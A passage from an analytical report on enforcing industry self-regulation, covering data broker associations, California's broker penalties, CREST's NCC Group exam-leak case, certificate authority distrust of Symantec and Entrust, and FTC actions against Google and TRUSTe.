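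The sale of location data is hard for a trade association to police. Most people have never heard of the brokers that sell their data, so they can't complain about them. The buyers know who the brokers are, but they want the data and have little reason to complain. The consumer who complained about Sonobi could tell that an opt-out had failed, but nobody can tell from their own phone who has bought its location history. To find out, an association's staff would have to examine a broker's contracts and customer lists, or trust the broker's answers.

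### The Individual Reference Services Group

At an FTC workshop in June 1997, companies that sold "look-up services", databases for finding or identifying people, announced that they had formed the Individual Reference Services Group. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, a critical history of privacy self-regulation, says the group reported 14 members, including Acxiom, LexisNexis and the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and Trans Union. In December, the FTC (1997) told Congress that its staff had encouraged the group to adopt effective rules.

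The companies that signed the Individual Reference Services Group's *Individual Reference Services Industry Principles* (1997) agreed to support them in their daily operations, though some of the principles could take up to a year to implement. The principles restricted how members used and distributed non-public information about people. Members also promised to supply such information only to companies that adopted or complied with the principles.

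In theory, that promise was a stronger threat than expulsion, because a company that broke the rules could lose its supply of data from the credit bureaus. The FTC commended the scheme, even though it relied on the same kind of joint refusal to deal that the agency had stopped in the 1941 dressmakers' guild case.

The principles required an annual outside review of each member's compliance, with a public summary of the results. The World Privacy Forum found signs on the group's website that some members had gone through these reviews, but the group didn't post the reports there. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the reviewers had found or how thorough they had been. The World Privacy Forum's history doesn't record a sanction against any member.

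The FTC recommended giving the group a chance to prove itself, even though the group's principles gave people no right to see the public-record information that members held about them. People therefore couldn't discover mistakes in that information. The group promised to revisit the question of access in 18 months.

The Individual Reference Services Group, a trade association for look-up companies, closed in September 2001. Its lawyer, Ron Plesser, said the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, now regulated the information. The World Privacy Forum called the law a "fig leaf", because look-up companies weren't financial institutions and Congress had passed the law almost two years earlier. The Forum thought members had stopped wanting to pay for self-regulation once they no longer felt threatened by legislation.

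This criticism goes a little too far. The Act also limits how companies reuse information they get from financial institutions, and companies didn't have to comply with the FTC's rules under it until July 2001. But the Act covered only part of what look-up services sold, so it doesn't explain why the group abandoned its principles for the rest.

The FTC eventually changed its mind about leaving the industry to regulate itself. AdExchanger's *FTC To Congress* reports that the agency asked Congress to legislate in 2014, after studying nine data brokers. Acxiom, a member of the 1997 group, was one of the nine.

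### The marketing associations

Companies that sell mailing lists and consumer data have also belonged to the marketing associations. The US Direct Marketing Association, now part of the Association of National Advertisers, had an ethics committee that contacted companies privately about suspected breaches. If a member refused to cooperate, the committee could publish the case and recommend that the board censure, suspend or expel the company. A member that cooperated could usually expect to stay anonymous.

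A separate commission investigates complaints against members of the UK's Data and Marketing Association and can recommend their removal. Like IAB's use of an outside monitor, this keeps competitors from judging each other, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting breaches. Someone who gets a nuisance call can complain about the caller, but rarely knows which broker sold the number.

Neither association is widely known to have expelled a major data broker. This is weak evidence about how members behaved, particularly in the US, where the committee had little reason to publish cases it had settled. The World Privacy Forum considered activities inside existing trade associations "difficult or impossible to assess" from the evidence available to outsiders.

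### Gravy Analytics and the NAI

The NAI's treatment of location brokers is easier to examine because the association publishes its members' names and the FTC has described in detail what several brokers did.

Gravy Analytics, a Virginia company, bought location data that other companies had gathered from phone apps. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc. and Venntel, Inc*, Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Each signal combined a phone's advertising ID, a code that lets marketers recognise the device, with coordinates accurate to about a metre.

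Gravy's customers could draw a boundary around a place and get a list of the phones that had been there. For one customer, Gravy listed the phones of people at particular churches, sorted by how often they attended. For another, it identified phones at events about breast cancer. Its subsidiary, Venntel, sold data to government contractors and advertised that tracking a phone could reveal where its owner slept and worked.

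The FTC alleged that people hadn't agreed to the sale of their location data and that Gravy hadn't taken reasonable steps to check whether they had. One supplier's consent screen began "Let's get you some cash" and asked for the user's location to show nearby offers, but didn't mention data brokers or the government. Another supplier reported that people had consented to sharing their data with named companies, and Gravy knew it wasn't one of them. Gravy kept buying from suppliers even when they refused to provide samples of their notices.

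Gravy joined the NAI in 2019, according to the NAI's *Annual Report 2019*. NAI staff presumably reviewed Gravy in 2020, because the *Annual Report 2020* (2022) doesn't list it among the members that missed that year's review. The NAI announced that staff had reviewed 87 returning members in 2020 and that none of the potential violations they identified were material.

The FTC didn't date all of the conduct, but some of it must have happened in 2020 or later, because one of the audience groups Gravy sold was "Pharmacy Visitor during COVID Quarantine".

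The NAI required opt-in consent for precise location data and detailed notice of how companies would use and share it, according to its *Best Practices Non-Marketing Uses of Data*. If the FTC's allegations are correct, some of Gravy's data fell well short of this standard. But NAI members rarely deal with the public and typically relied on apps and websites to obtain consent. NAI staff could therefore review a broker without seeing the screen on which users supposedly agreed.

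The rules on sales to government were weaker. The NAI banned the use of advertising data in decisions about matters such as jobs and insurance, but MediaPost's *NAI Issues New Recommendations Regarding Location And Health Data* reported that it had taken no position on most other uses outside marketing. In 2020 it recommended that companies tell people about such uses, which could include law enforcement. This was only a recommendation, so Venntel's line of business didn't in itself break the code.

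The FTC announced its case against Gravy and Venntel in December 2024, the same month the NAI replaced its paused code with the five principles. The FTC charged the companies with unfair conduct, a charge that didn't depend on a broken promise to follow the code.

In January 2025, the FTC (2025) announced a final order that prohibits the companies from selling sensitive location data. Gravy must also assess its suppliers every year and stop using data from any that can't show valid consent. Each violation could cost up to $51,744, according to Biometric Update's *FTC cracks down on two data brokers*. The NAI could have asked for similar supplier checks in its annual reviews. Gravy already had questionnaires on file in which suppliers had dodged questions about consent, so anyone entitled to ask for the evidence could have found it fairly easily.

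The NAI's *Members* page did not list Gravy in July 2026, but it is unclear when Gravy left. Its 2023 merger with another location company, Unacast, may explain its absence. The NAI's status pages don't help outsiders tell whether a company left because of a merger or as a punishment. For example, the NAI's *Membership Status Update* on AdFire Health gives the date its membership ended but no reason.

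The NAI is not publicly known to have sanctioned Gravy. In a footnote to its annual report for 2025, the NAI (2026) cites the FTC's order as an example to other members of the checks that regulators expect on suppliers. The footnote doesn't mention that Gravy had been a member.

### Members that stayed

Gravy is not the only location broker that the FTC has pursued, and at least two of the others are still NAI members.

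| Company | NAI membership | FTC action | Enhanced location standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravy Analytics | Joined 2019, not listed in July 2026 | Final order, January 2025 | Not an adopter as of October 2024 |
| X-Mode, now Outlogic | Member since 2020 | Order, 2024 | Adopted by October 2024 |
| InMarket | Listed in July 2026 | Order, 2024 | Adopted by October 2024 |
| Kochava | Not listed in July 2026 | Lawsuit, 2022, later settled | Not an adopter as of October 2024 |
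| Mobilewalla | Not listed in July 2026 | Final order, early 2025 | Not an adopter as of October 2024 |

X-Mode, which the NAI admitted as a member in 2020, is the association's most awkward case. That December, Apple and Google told app developers to remove X-Mode's tracking code after press reports that data from it had reached US military contractors. In 2024 the FTC banned the company, by then called Outlogic, from selling sensitive location data.

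Outlogic kept its membership throughout. The NAI has a page verifying that Outlogic is a member and commits to the association's framework, but the page doesn't mention the FTC's order. An association could reasonably keep such a company in, since staff can go on reviewing it and the order may have forced it to improve. But a customer who relied on the NAI's verification would learn nothing about the company's history. Apple and Google, which control the main app stores, had imposed a far more serious penalty on X-Mode, as Outlogic was then called, because it needed apps to supply its data.

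Kochava and Mobilewalla may never have belonged to the NAI, so their cases don't show that the NAI overlooked anything. The Mobilewalla case shows how hard some data collection is to detect. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC alleged that Mobilewalla gathered data from other brokers and from the automated auctions that sell advertising space. The FTC's order stopped it from collecting data from auctions it had lost. A person looking at an advert can't see which company won the auction or which losing bidders kept a record.

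### A voluntary standard for sensitive places

In June 2022 the NAI launched enhanced standards for members that use precise location data to work out where people go. Cuebiq, Foursquare and Precisely PlaceIQ were the first to sign, according to the NAI (2022). InMarket and Outlogic had joined them by October 2024, when the NAI (2024) counted five adopters. Both companies were under FTC orders by then, though either might have signed before the FTC acted. Adoption is optional for members, so the standards are more like a pledge within the association than part of its code.

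The NAI's *Precise Location Information Solution Provider Voluntary Enhanced Standards* (2025) lists sensitive places, including places of worship, prisons, abortion clinics, military bases and the sites of ongoing political protests. Signatories may not use or sell information about a phone's activity at any such place they know of. They must keep a directory of the more easily classified places, or check every place in their data before selling it. Their contracts must forbid customers to connect a person with a sensitive place. Signatories may not sell precise location data for law enforcement, national security or bounty hunting unless a valid legal obligation requires it.

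These are good rules that would have forbidden Gravy's lists of churchgoers and much of Venntel's government business. But Gravy wasn't one of the five adopters, and a company that profits from such sales has a reason not to adopt them.

The rules also have limits for companies that sign up to them. Because the main ban covers only "known" sensitive places, a signatory with a poor directory has fewer places to avoid. If a psychotherapist and an estate agent share a building, a signatory may use the building's coordinates as long as it links them to the estate agent. A buyer could presumably look up the other tenants, although the contract would forbid it to link the coordinates to the psychotherapist.

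NAI staff assess signatories once a year and review the lists and samples of sensitive places that the companies provide. If a company hasn't materially complied, the NAI "may remove" it from the standards. A delisted company would apparently remain an NAI member. The standards don't provide for a fine, a public finding or a referral.

According to the NAI, signatories in the 2025 assessments identified sensitive places in different ways, such as buying databases, searching for keywords or checking by hand, and no method was clearly best. All of them had difficulty with temporary sites, such as a convention centre that might be sensitive only during a health conference. Several companies also protected places the rules didn't cover, such as gun shops. Signatories reported that they often turned down risky business and that requests from law enforcement had "not been overwhelming".

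The last two findings rest on what the companies told staff. The NAI didn't publish how many sensitive places the signatories had missed, or name any company that fell short. A test in which staff bought data from a signatory and looked for visits to clinics would be much more informative.

### State broker laws

California instead finds data brokers by requiring them to register every January with the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, and pay a fee. The requirement is part of its Delete Act, passed in October 2023. A broker that misses the deadline can be liable for $200 a day. Since August 1, 2026, registered brokers have also had to process requests from DROP, a state platform that lets a Californian ask all of them at once to delete their data.

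CalPrivacy set up a strike force for broker cases in November 2025. The next month it announced that a Nevada marketing firm would pay $56,600 for failing to register (Orrick, *California Privacy Protection Agency fines marketing firm*, 2025). In January 2026 it fined Datamasters $45,000 and S&P Global $62,600 for the same failure (Wyrick Robbins, *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown*, 2026). Datamasters was a small firm that sold lists of people based on sensitive characteristics, while S&P Global is a financial data company for which the fine is trivial.

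The largest of these penalties was $116,490, against LocateSmarter in August 2026. The company had registered late and required people to give part of their Social Security number to opt out, according to Orrick's *CalPrivacy fines data broker for alleged opt-out and registration violations* (2026). CalPrivacy also penalised Cybba and SalesIntel Research in August and September, according to Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments* (2026).

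CalPrivacy is stricter than the NAI even about honest mistakes. The NAI usually did not sanction members who corrected their mistakes promptly. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026), CalPrivacy fined WINR Data, Clarivate and Decision Resources in June 2026 for errors in their registry entries, although all three had registered on time and corrected the errors voluntarily. CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) warned brokers that they could be fined for each day an error remains in the registry.

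In ten months, CalPrivacy publicly penalised at least nine companies. The NAI found no material violation from 2014 to 2018 or in 2020, and there is no public record of it sanctioning a location broker. The NAI does look at more companies. In its 2025 cycle, staff completed more than 70 reviews and told some members to make changes, such as removing references to outdated NAI tools, but these were corrections rather than penalties, and the NAI didn't name the companies.

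The comparison makes California look better than it should in one respect, because most of its cases concerned registration, which is much easier to check than what a broker does with location history. A broker could register on time, describe itself accurately and still sell data that many people would want it to keep private. The four penalties with published amounts here total about $281,000, which won't deter a large company.

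The deletion platform could change that. Barnes & Thornburg calculated that a broker with data on 5,000 people who had asked for deletion could face $45 million in fines if it ignored them for 45 days. The NAI reported that some small member companies that had received few or no deletion requests were getting dozens or hundreds a month after they registered as brokers in California. Many of these requests came from agents acting for consumers, and members often couldn't match them to a phone or verify them, so more requests didn't always lead to more deletions. Michael Macko, CalPrivacy's head of enforcement, has urged other advertising technology companies to check whether they should have registered (CalPrivacy, 2026).

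Other states have restricted the sale itself. The NAI reports that after Maryland and Oregon limited sales of precise location data, some companies withdrew location services from those states and others stopped using precise data there. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than a count of fines, although it comes from an association that thinks such laws go too far.

The NAI (2026) told CalPrivacy in April that sweeping bans in Maryland, Oregon and Virginia had curtailed legitimate business. But it also supported legal limits on companies voluntarily giving a person's data to law enforcement without that person's consent. Its enhanced standards already forbid signatories from doing this, and a law would extend the rule to brokers that never signed, such as Gravy.

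## Investigations and pledges in cybersecurity

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. CREST, a British non-profit, accredits the firms that do this work and sets exams for the testers. Member companies must sign a "binding and enforceable" code of conduct every year, according to CREST's *Company Complaints Handing Process*. In August 2020 CREST had to investigate NCC Group, one of its most prominent members.

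### The leaked exam files

That month somebody posted about 400 files on GitHub and Dropbox. They included documents with NCC Group's branding, and some concerned two CREST exams, on testing infrastructure and testing web applications. CREST considered the material out of date but changed the exams as a precaution, according to Muncaster in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*.

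Mark Turner, the chair of CREST's British arm, was also a director at NCC Group, and he recused himself from the investigation. Rob Dartnall, who ran another security company, became interim chair and was elected to the post in March 2021 (CREST, *The Bulletin*, April 2021). Turner stayed on the executive, CREST's elected committee, until June 2021, when he left after six continuous years (CREST, *The Bulletin*, July 2021).

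CREST appointed an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. He interviewed 22 people in confidence and ordered a review of NCC Group's training material. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, was also involved. Muncaster describes the Centre's work as a separate investigation, while PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* describes it as help with CREST's investigation.

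CREST published its findings in August 2021. Of the roughly 400 files, 25 had concerning content, including notes candidates had written from memory after an exam. On two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code and their non-disclosure agreements. CREST found no sign in the results that NCC Group's candidates had gained an advantage. Nobody has established who posted the files.

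CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible", meaning the company had to answer for its employees' conduct even if it didn't know about it. The Security Industry Association's human rights principle, by contrast, covers only members that act knowingly. CREST would have struggled to find NCC Group in breach of such a rule, because the investigator found no evidence that the company knew of the conduct or condoned it.

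The case casts doubt on CREST's ability to detect cheating. According to NCC Group (2021), the conduct had stopped by 2014. CREST learned of it about six years later from an anonymous leak.

### A mild sanction

NCC Group kept its membership because CREST decided that the breaches fell below its threshold for expulsion. CREST instead imposed new security and process requirements. NCC Group accepted the requirements in full and said it had already improved its processes after an internal investigation. It didn't list the requirements in its statement, so customers couldn't tell from the statement how demanding they were.

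CREST publicly named NCC Group as responsible for breaches of its code, which amounts to a reprimand and makes the outcome a sanction. The requirements alone look more like correction than punishment, since NCC Group could meet them without losing any business. The sanction was lighter than the three years of outside audits that the NAI ordered for Epic Marketplace.

Some people in the industry wanted tougher action, but Muncaster thought that would have been unfair without evidence that NCC Group had approved of the conduct. CREST's president, Ian Glover, called the response "entirely proportionate". He also pointed out that every member pays the same dues, so CREST would lose no more in dues by expelling NCC Group than by expelling a tiny firm. Many associations lack this sensible safeguard, but it doesn't cover exam fees, and a large employer of testers presumably brings in more of those.

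Glover's claim that CREST had ensured "total independence" was less convincing. The outside investigator gathered the facts, but a panel of NCC Group's industry peers from CREST's executive made the recommendations. Panel members might have wanted to damage a competitor, or to go easy on it in case their own firms' training notes leaked.

### The report CREST didn't publish

In May 2021, before it announced the findings, CREST said it would not publish the investigator's report, which security researchers had expected to read. According to the Pwnie Awards' *CREST / NCC Group* (2021), CREST had asked people to send in evidence and had kept its members informed of progress, then quietly announced the refusal on its website. The source is a nomination for "Most Epic Fail" at the Pwnies, satirical prizes that security researchers hand out each year.

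CREST considered the report confidential because of how the investigator had collected the information. Twenty-two people had spoken to him in confidence, and penetration testing is a small enough profession that colleagues could probably recognise an account of a particular training session. Future witnesses would also be less willing to talk if CREST broke that confidence.

The critics still had a point, because the promise to witnesses protects their names and what they said, but doesn't obviously protect the investigator's reasoning or the test he used to pick 25 files out of 400. CREST did publish its own shorter report with the August statement, but readers had to trust CREST's summary of an investigation into a company whose director had chaired CREST until the leak.

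Glover, who had led CREST for almost 13 years, announced his retirement in June 2021. The Pwnie Awards nomination also contained a hint that the scandal had pushed him out. Glover said he had been planning to retire for some time, and there is no public evidence that the scandal was the cause.

### CREST's rules since 2021

CREST has since written clearer rules on exam material. Its *Code of Conduct* (2024) requires companies to make sure that internal training doesn't reveal exam content, and to tell CREST as soon as they learn of a suspected breach. CREST can suspend or remove a company, bar its staff from exams and make it pay for the investigation. A separate code for people who hold CREST qualifications (CREST, 2026) lets it revoke all the qualifications of anyone who prepared with unauthorised material, which CREST made explicit in February 2024. This fills a gap in the NCC Group case,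 in which the individuals involved went largely unpunished.

The company code also forbids members from disparaging CREST, and CREST decides "in its sole discretion" what is objectionable. A member that publicly attacked CREST's handling of a case like NCC Group's could therefore itself be accused of breaking the code.

Complaints are now more private than the NCC Group case was. Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), CREST's head of governance investigates, overseen by the chief executive. The elected councils that represent members normally learn the details only if CREST recommends removing a company or revoking someone's qualification, or if the case leads to legal action. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement first. This keeps most cases away from a company's competitors, although CREST can hand part of an investigation to a regional council.

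CREST's complaints process resembles mediation more than a trial. The accused company has to consent to the procedure, and it and CREST then agree on the recommendations. The person who complained receives a summary. A company facing suspension or removal can appeal to CREST's international council. CREST may inform "appropriate third parties" of a removal, but the process doesn't provide for publishing any outcome.

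There is no widely reported case of CREST suspending or expelling a member since 2021. Brian Honan, founder of the security consultancy BH Consulting, told Muncaster that the industry lacked accountability for individuals, companies and certification bodies, and compared it unfavourably with professions that can stop people from practising.

### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord is a pledge, so its signatories have no membership to lose. Microsoft led 34 technology companies, including Cisco, Facebook and Symantec, in signing it in April 2018, and the list later grew to more than 150. They promised to protect all their customers everywhere, help users defend themselves, work with each other on security, and not help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses.

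The accord does not define a breach or set out a procedure for handling complaints or removing signatories. The signatories pledged to report publicly on their progress but appointed no one to check their reports. There is no widely reported case of a signatory being removed for its conduct.

At least two of the original signatories have faced serious accusations that bear on their promises. Avast, a Czech antivirus company, promised products that prioritise security and privacy. When it signed, it was selling detailed records of its users' web browsing through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. It closed Jumpshot in January 2020 after journalists exposed the sales. In February 2024 the FTC announced that Avast would pay $16.5 million and stop selling browsing data for advertising. The FTC based its case on what Avast had told its users, some of whom had installed the software to block tracking,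 and not on the accord.

Microsoft's case is less clear. Chinese hackers broke into its email service in 2023 and read the messages of senior US officials. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called its security culture inadequate. These findings don't prove that Microsoft broke the accord, because the promise to protect customers is partly a promise to try. But nobody at the accord had the job of deciding whether Microsoft had broken it. After pressure from the government and its customers, Microsoft promised to put security ahead of new features and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

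The accord's promise not to help governments launch cyberattacks on civilians may be more demanding, since giving such help is a choice rather than a failure of care. It is also the hardest promise for outsiders to check, because such work would normally be secret.

### Who decides which websites a browser trusts

Companies that verify websites' identity face a much harsher system of enforcement. These companies, called certificate authorities, check that an applicant controls a web address and then sign a certificate, a small file confirming that a particular encryption key belongs to that address. The website uses the certificate to identify itself to browsers.

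Every browser relies on a list of certificate authorities it trusts. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that the bank's certificate traces back to an authority on the list. If it doesn't, the browser shows a full-page warning, and most customers would leave. Because nearly any authority on the list can issue a certificate for nearly any web address, one careless authority could help a criminal impersonate a bank that has never done business with it.

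The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that certificate authorities and browser makers formed in 2005, publishes Baseline Requirements for how an authority must check applicants, what a certificate must contain and how quickly the authority must cancel a faulty one. But the forum doesn't punish authorities that break these rules. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, each keep their own list of trusted authorities and decide separately whom to remove.

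Browser makers have more power over certificate authorities than their votes in the CA/Browser Forum give them. In 2019 the forum voted on cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. The browser makers supported the change, but it failed because most of the certificate authorities voted against it. A few months later Apple announced that its devices would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. The authorities had to comply, and the forum added the limit to its own rules in 2020.

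Rule violations are also much easier to detect among certificate authorities than in penetration testing or data brokerage. Authorities record certificates in public logs that anyone can search for mistakes, and Chrome has required this logging for all new certificates since 2018. Mozilla expects an authority that breaks the rules to file a public incident report, which competitors and independent researchers then examine closely.

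### Symantec

Symantec, the maker of Norton antivirus software, was one of the largest certificate authorities. In September 2015 Google found in public certificate logs that a Symantec brand, Thawte, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Symantec said the certificate was a test and dismissed the employees responsible. It first counted 23 test certificates. After Google easily found more, Symantec reported another 164 for other organisations' addresses and 2,458 for unregistered addresses. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

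In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. They were traced to outside firms that Symantec had allowed to check applicants on its behalf. That March, Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer, wrote that the problem extended to at least 30,000 certificates over several years, and proposed that Chrome gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates.

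Symantec replied that only 127 certificates were faulty and that no consumer had been harmed. Symantec counted certificates it had found to be wrong, while Google counted those handled by the poorly supervised firms, whose checks it could no longer rely on. Google's figure was more relevant to deciding whether to trust Symantec, but it made the known errors sound far more numerous than they were.

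After months of argument, Google settled its timetable in July 2017. Chrome began rejecting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems in October. Mozilla planned to finish at about the same time but postponed its last step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites were still using the certificates.

In August 2017, before the deadline, Symantec agreed to sell the business to DigiCert, a smaller rival, for about $950 million and a stake of roughly 30 per cent in DigiCert. It had bought most of the business from VeriSign in 2010 for about $1.28 billion. Because DigiCert paid partly in shares, it is hard to tell how much Symantec lost, but Symantec no longer ran a certificate authority. In April 2018, Symantec was among the first signatories of the Tech Accord, and Chrome began to reject its certificates.

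### Entrust

Entrust's fault looked trivial by comparison. In March 2024 it emerged that the company had issued more than 26,000 certificates without a required link to its own policies. The missing link didn't help anyone impersonate a website. The rules still gave Entrust five days to cancel the certificates, but it initially refused, arguing that cancelling them would disrupt its customers. It also kept issuing certificates with the same fault after learning of the problem.

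Browser makers worried more about a certificate authority choosing which rules to follow than about the link. In May, Mozilla listed Entrust's recent failures and asked for a plan. It found the first reply inadequate and noted that Entrust had made similar promises after similar incidents in 2020. On June 27, 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept commitments. Mozilla made its own announcement in July, and Apple also withdrew trust.

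Google chose a less disruptive method than it had used with Symantec, perhaps because it had learned from that case. Certificates that Entrust had issued before the cut-off, which Google later moved to November 2024, kept working until they expired, so websites could change supplier at their next renewal.

Entrust first tried to keep its customers by reselling certificates from another authority, SSL.com. In January 2025 it sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, for an undisclosed price. Entrust survived because it sells other products, such as identity checks and equipment for issuing bank cards.

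The NAI would probably have treated the missing link as a minor breach and closed the case once Entrust fixed it. Browser makers also let certificate authorities correct honest mistakes, and they see many every year. The NAI and browser makers differ in what they do when a company won't correct a mistake, or keeps promising to improve and doesn't.

### Punishment by an association and by a gatekeeper

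When a browser maker stops trusting a certificate authority, the authority loses the product it sells, whereas expulsion from an association ends only its membership. Entrust could have stayed in the CA/Browser Forum and still had no usable certificates for ordinary websites. IAB Europe's suspensions in online advertising work similarly, though they depend partly on Google's rules.

CREST has some of this power because other organisations rely on its accreditation. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which tests banks' defences against simulated attacks, uses CREST-accredited firms. A company that CREST expelled could therefore lose that work, although the Bank of England would be the one controlling access to it.

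Browser makers also have better incentives to punish certificate authorities. They don't depend on the authorities' dues, and their own users suffer if an authority vouches for a criminal. Each browser maker can act alone, without a vote by the authority's competitors, so its decision looks less like the joint boycotts that courts have condemned. And because the evidence is mostly public, an authority can dispute it in front of people who understand it, as Symantec did at length.

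Gatekeepers can still have conflicts of interest. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it gains a little whenever a rival disappears. An authority that thinks Google has treated it unfairly has no independent tribunal to appeal to, whereas a member facing removal from CREST can at least appeal to a council. The best protection is that there are several browser makers. Mozilla, which doesn't sell certificates, and Apple reached conclusions similar to Google's about Entrust.

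Gatekeepers also hesitate when punishment would hurt their own users. Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of the valid certificates that Firefox users encountered in early 2015, according to figures Sleevi cited. Rejecting those certificates overnight would have broken a large part of the web, and people might have blamed the browser. More than three years passed between Google's discovery of the google.com certificate and the end of trust in Symantec's old systems.

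The browser makers acted much faster against DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority. In August 2011 it emerged that hackers had used its systems to create a false certificate for Google, which somebody then used to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt before the end of September. Its failure was much more dangerous than Symantec's, which explains most of the difference in speed. But few websites outside the Netherlands used its certificates, so removing it also caused the browser makers little trouble.

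## When regulators enforce a broken promise

A certificate authority that breaks a promise answers to browser makers. Most companies have no such gatekeeper, but a government regulator can still act against them. In the US, the main law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Section 5 doesn't mention association codes, but a false public claim to follow one can count as deceptive.

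### What the FTC has to show

Under the FTC's test, restated in the Federal Register (2016), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Its 1983 policy statement on deception lists failure to perform promised services as one example, which is a fair description of signing a code and ignoring it.

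Precise rules make such a case much easier. Suppose an advertising company claims on its website to follow a code that requires opt-out cookies to last five years, as the NAI's 2018 code did. If its cookies expire after a month, the claim is plainly false, and people who relied on the opt-out would care. If the code only requires members to respect consumer choice, the company can reply that it offers a choice of some kind. The FTC would then have to show that reasonable people took the phrase to mean something more specific.

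A company that never mentions the code in public is even safer from regulators, so it matters that IAB and the NAI tell members to announce their adherence.

The FTC can also charge a company with unfairness, even if the company made no promise. The FTC must show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It used this charge against Gravy Analytics.

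Under Section 5, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, though it can sometimes recover money in other ways. It usually gets an order forbidding the company to repeat the deception, and the company can then face civil penalties for each violation of that order. A company's first false claim about a code may therefore lead to legal fees and years of supervision but no fine.

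### Google and the Safari cookies

Google was already under an FTC order when it was accused of breaking the NAI's code. In October 2011 it had settled charges over Google Buzz, a social network that used private information from people's Gmail accounts. The resulting order forbade Google to misrepresent how it collected private information, how far users could control this, or whether it belonged to or complied with any privacy programme. Google said it belonged to the NAI and complied with its code, so if that was false, Google had violated the order.

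Apple's Safari browser blocked most advertising cookies by default. Google offered users of some other browsers a plugin for opting out of its tracking. It had no plugin for Safari, but told Safari users that leaving the default settings alone "effectively accomplishes the same thing". According to the FTC, for several months in 2011 and 2012 Google exploited an exception in those settings to place a temporary cookie from DoubleClick, its advertising network. Once Safari accepted that cookie, it let in all the others from DoubleClick, including the tracking cookie that Google had said Safari would block.

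The government's August 2012 complaint charged Google separately under the two parts of the Buzz settlement, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2012). One charge concerned what Google had told Safari users about tracking and targeted adverts. The other concerned the NAI's code, which required members to post a notice describing the data they collected. Google hadn't told users about the Safari cookies, so the FTC alleged that the company had violated the code and misrepresented its compliance.

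Google denied liability but agreed to pay $22.5 million, at the time the largest penalty for violating an FTC order. In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012), the four commissioners who supported the settlement called this an appropriate remedy for misleading Safari users about how to avoid Google's targeted advertising, and didn't mention the NAI. Neither they nor the court divided the sum between the charges, but the FTC would probably have sought about the same amount if Google had never joined the association.

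The code did add a second legal argument. The main charge depended on a specific false statement to Safari users. Under the NAI charge, Google's claim to follow the code was false because Google had left out a notice the code required. That argument would be more useful against a company that had told its users nothing specific except that it followed the code.

The lawyers Halm and Scott, in *Google Settles Further Privacy Claims*, called this the FTC's first effort to punish a company for allegedly violating an industry's self-regulatory code. They noted that the charge rested on the Buzz settlement, and that Facebook had accepted a similar condition in its own settlement. The FTC could have made the same accusation against a company without such a settlement, but it couldn't normally have asked for a penalty.

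Consumer Watchdog thought $22.5 million was far too little. It calculated that if one in a thousand Safari users had seen the false statement, the maximum penalty would exceed $3 billion. The court approved the settlement anyway, noting that the complaint didn't allege that consumers had lost money or that Google had earned significant revenue from the cookies. The case doesn't seem to have hurt Google's position in the NAI for long, since a Google employee was on the association's board in 2018.

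### TRUSTe's missing checks

A monitor can also deceive the public about its own work. TRUSTe, which handled complaints about the NAI in the association's early years, sold privacy seals that websites could display if they met its requirements. It said on its website that it recertified every seal holder every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

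TRUSTe had also given its clients privacy policy wording that described it as a non-profit. It became a for-profit company in 2008 but didn't require clients to correct the description.

TRUSTe settled in November 2014, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. JD Supra's *FTC Challenges Privacy Self-Regulation* describes the payment as disgorgement, the surrender of money made through wrongdoing. The order also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or giving other companies the means to mislead people about it. TRUSTe didn't admit wrongdoing, but its chief executive, Chris Babel, said it regretted not living up to "our own standards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

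TRUSTe had advertised checks it hadn't carried out, and that was enough for the FTC to act without showing that any website with a seal had mishandled data. An association that promises yearly reviews runs the same risk if its staff skip them. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord faces much less risk because it never promised that anyone would check its signatories. The law on deception thus gives monitors good reason to carry out the checks they promise, but it also gives them a reason to promise fewer.

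### The Student Privacy Pledge

In 2014 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that technology companies help to fund, created the Student Privacy Pledge with a trade association, the Software and Information Industry Association, and then ran it. Nearly 500 companies that sell technology to schools eventually signed, promising among other things to keep students' data secure and to limit how they used and shared it.

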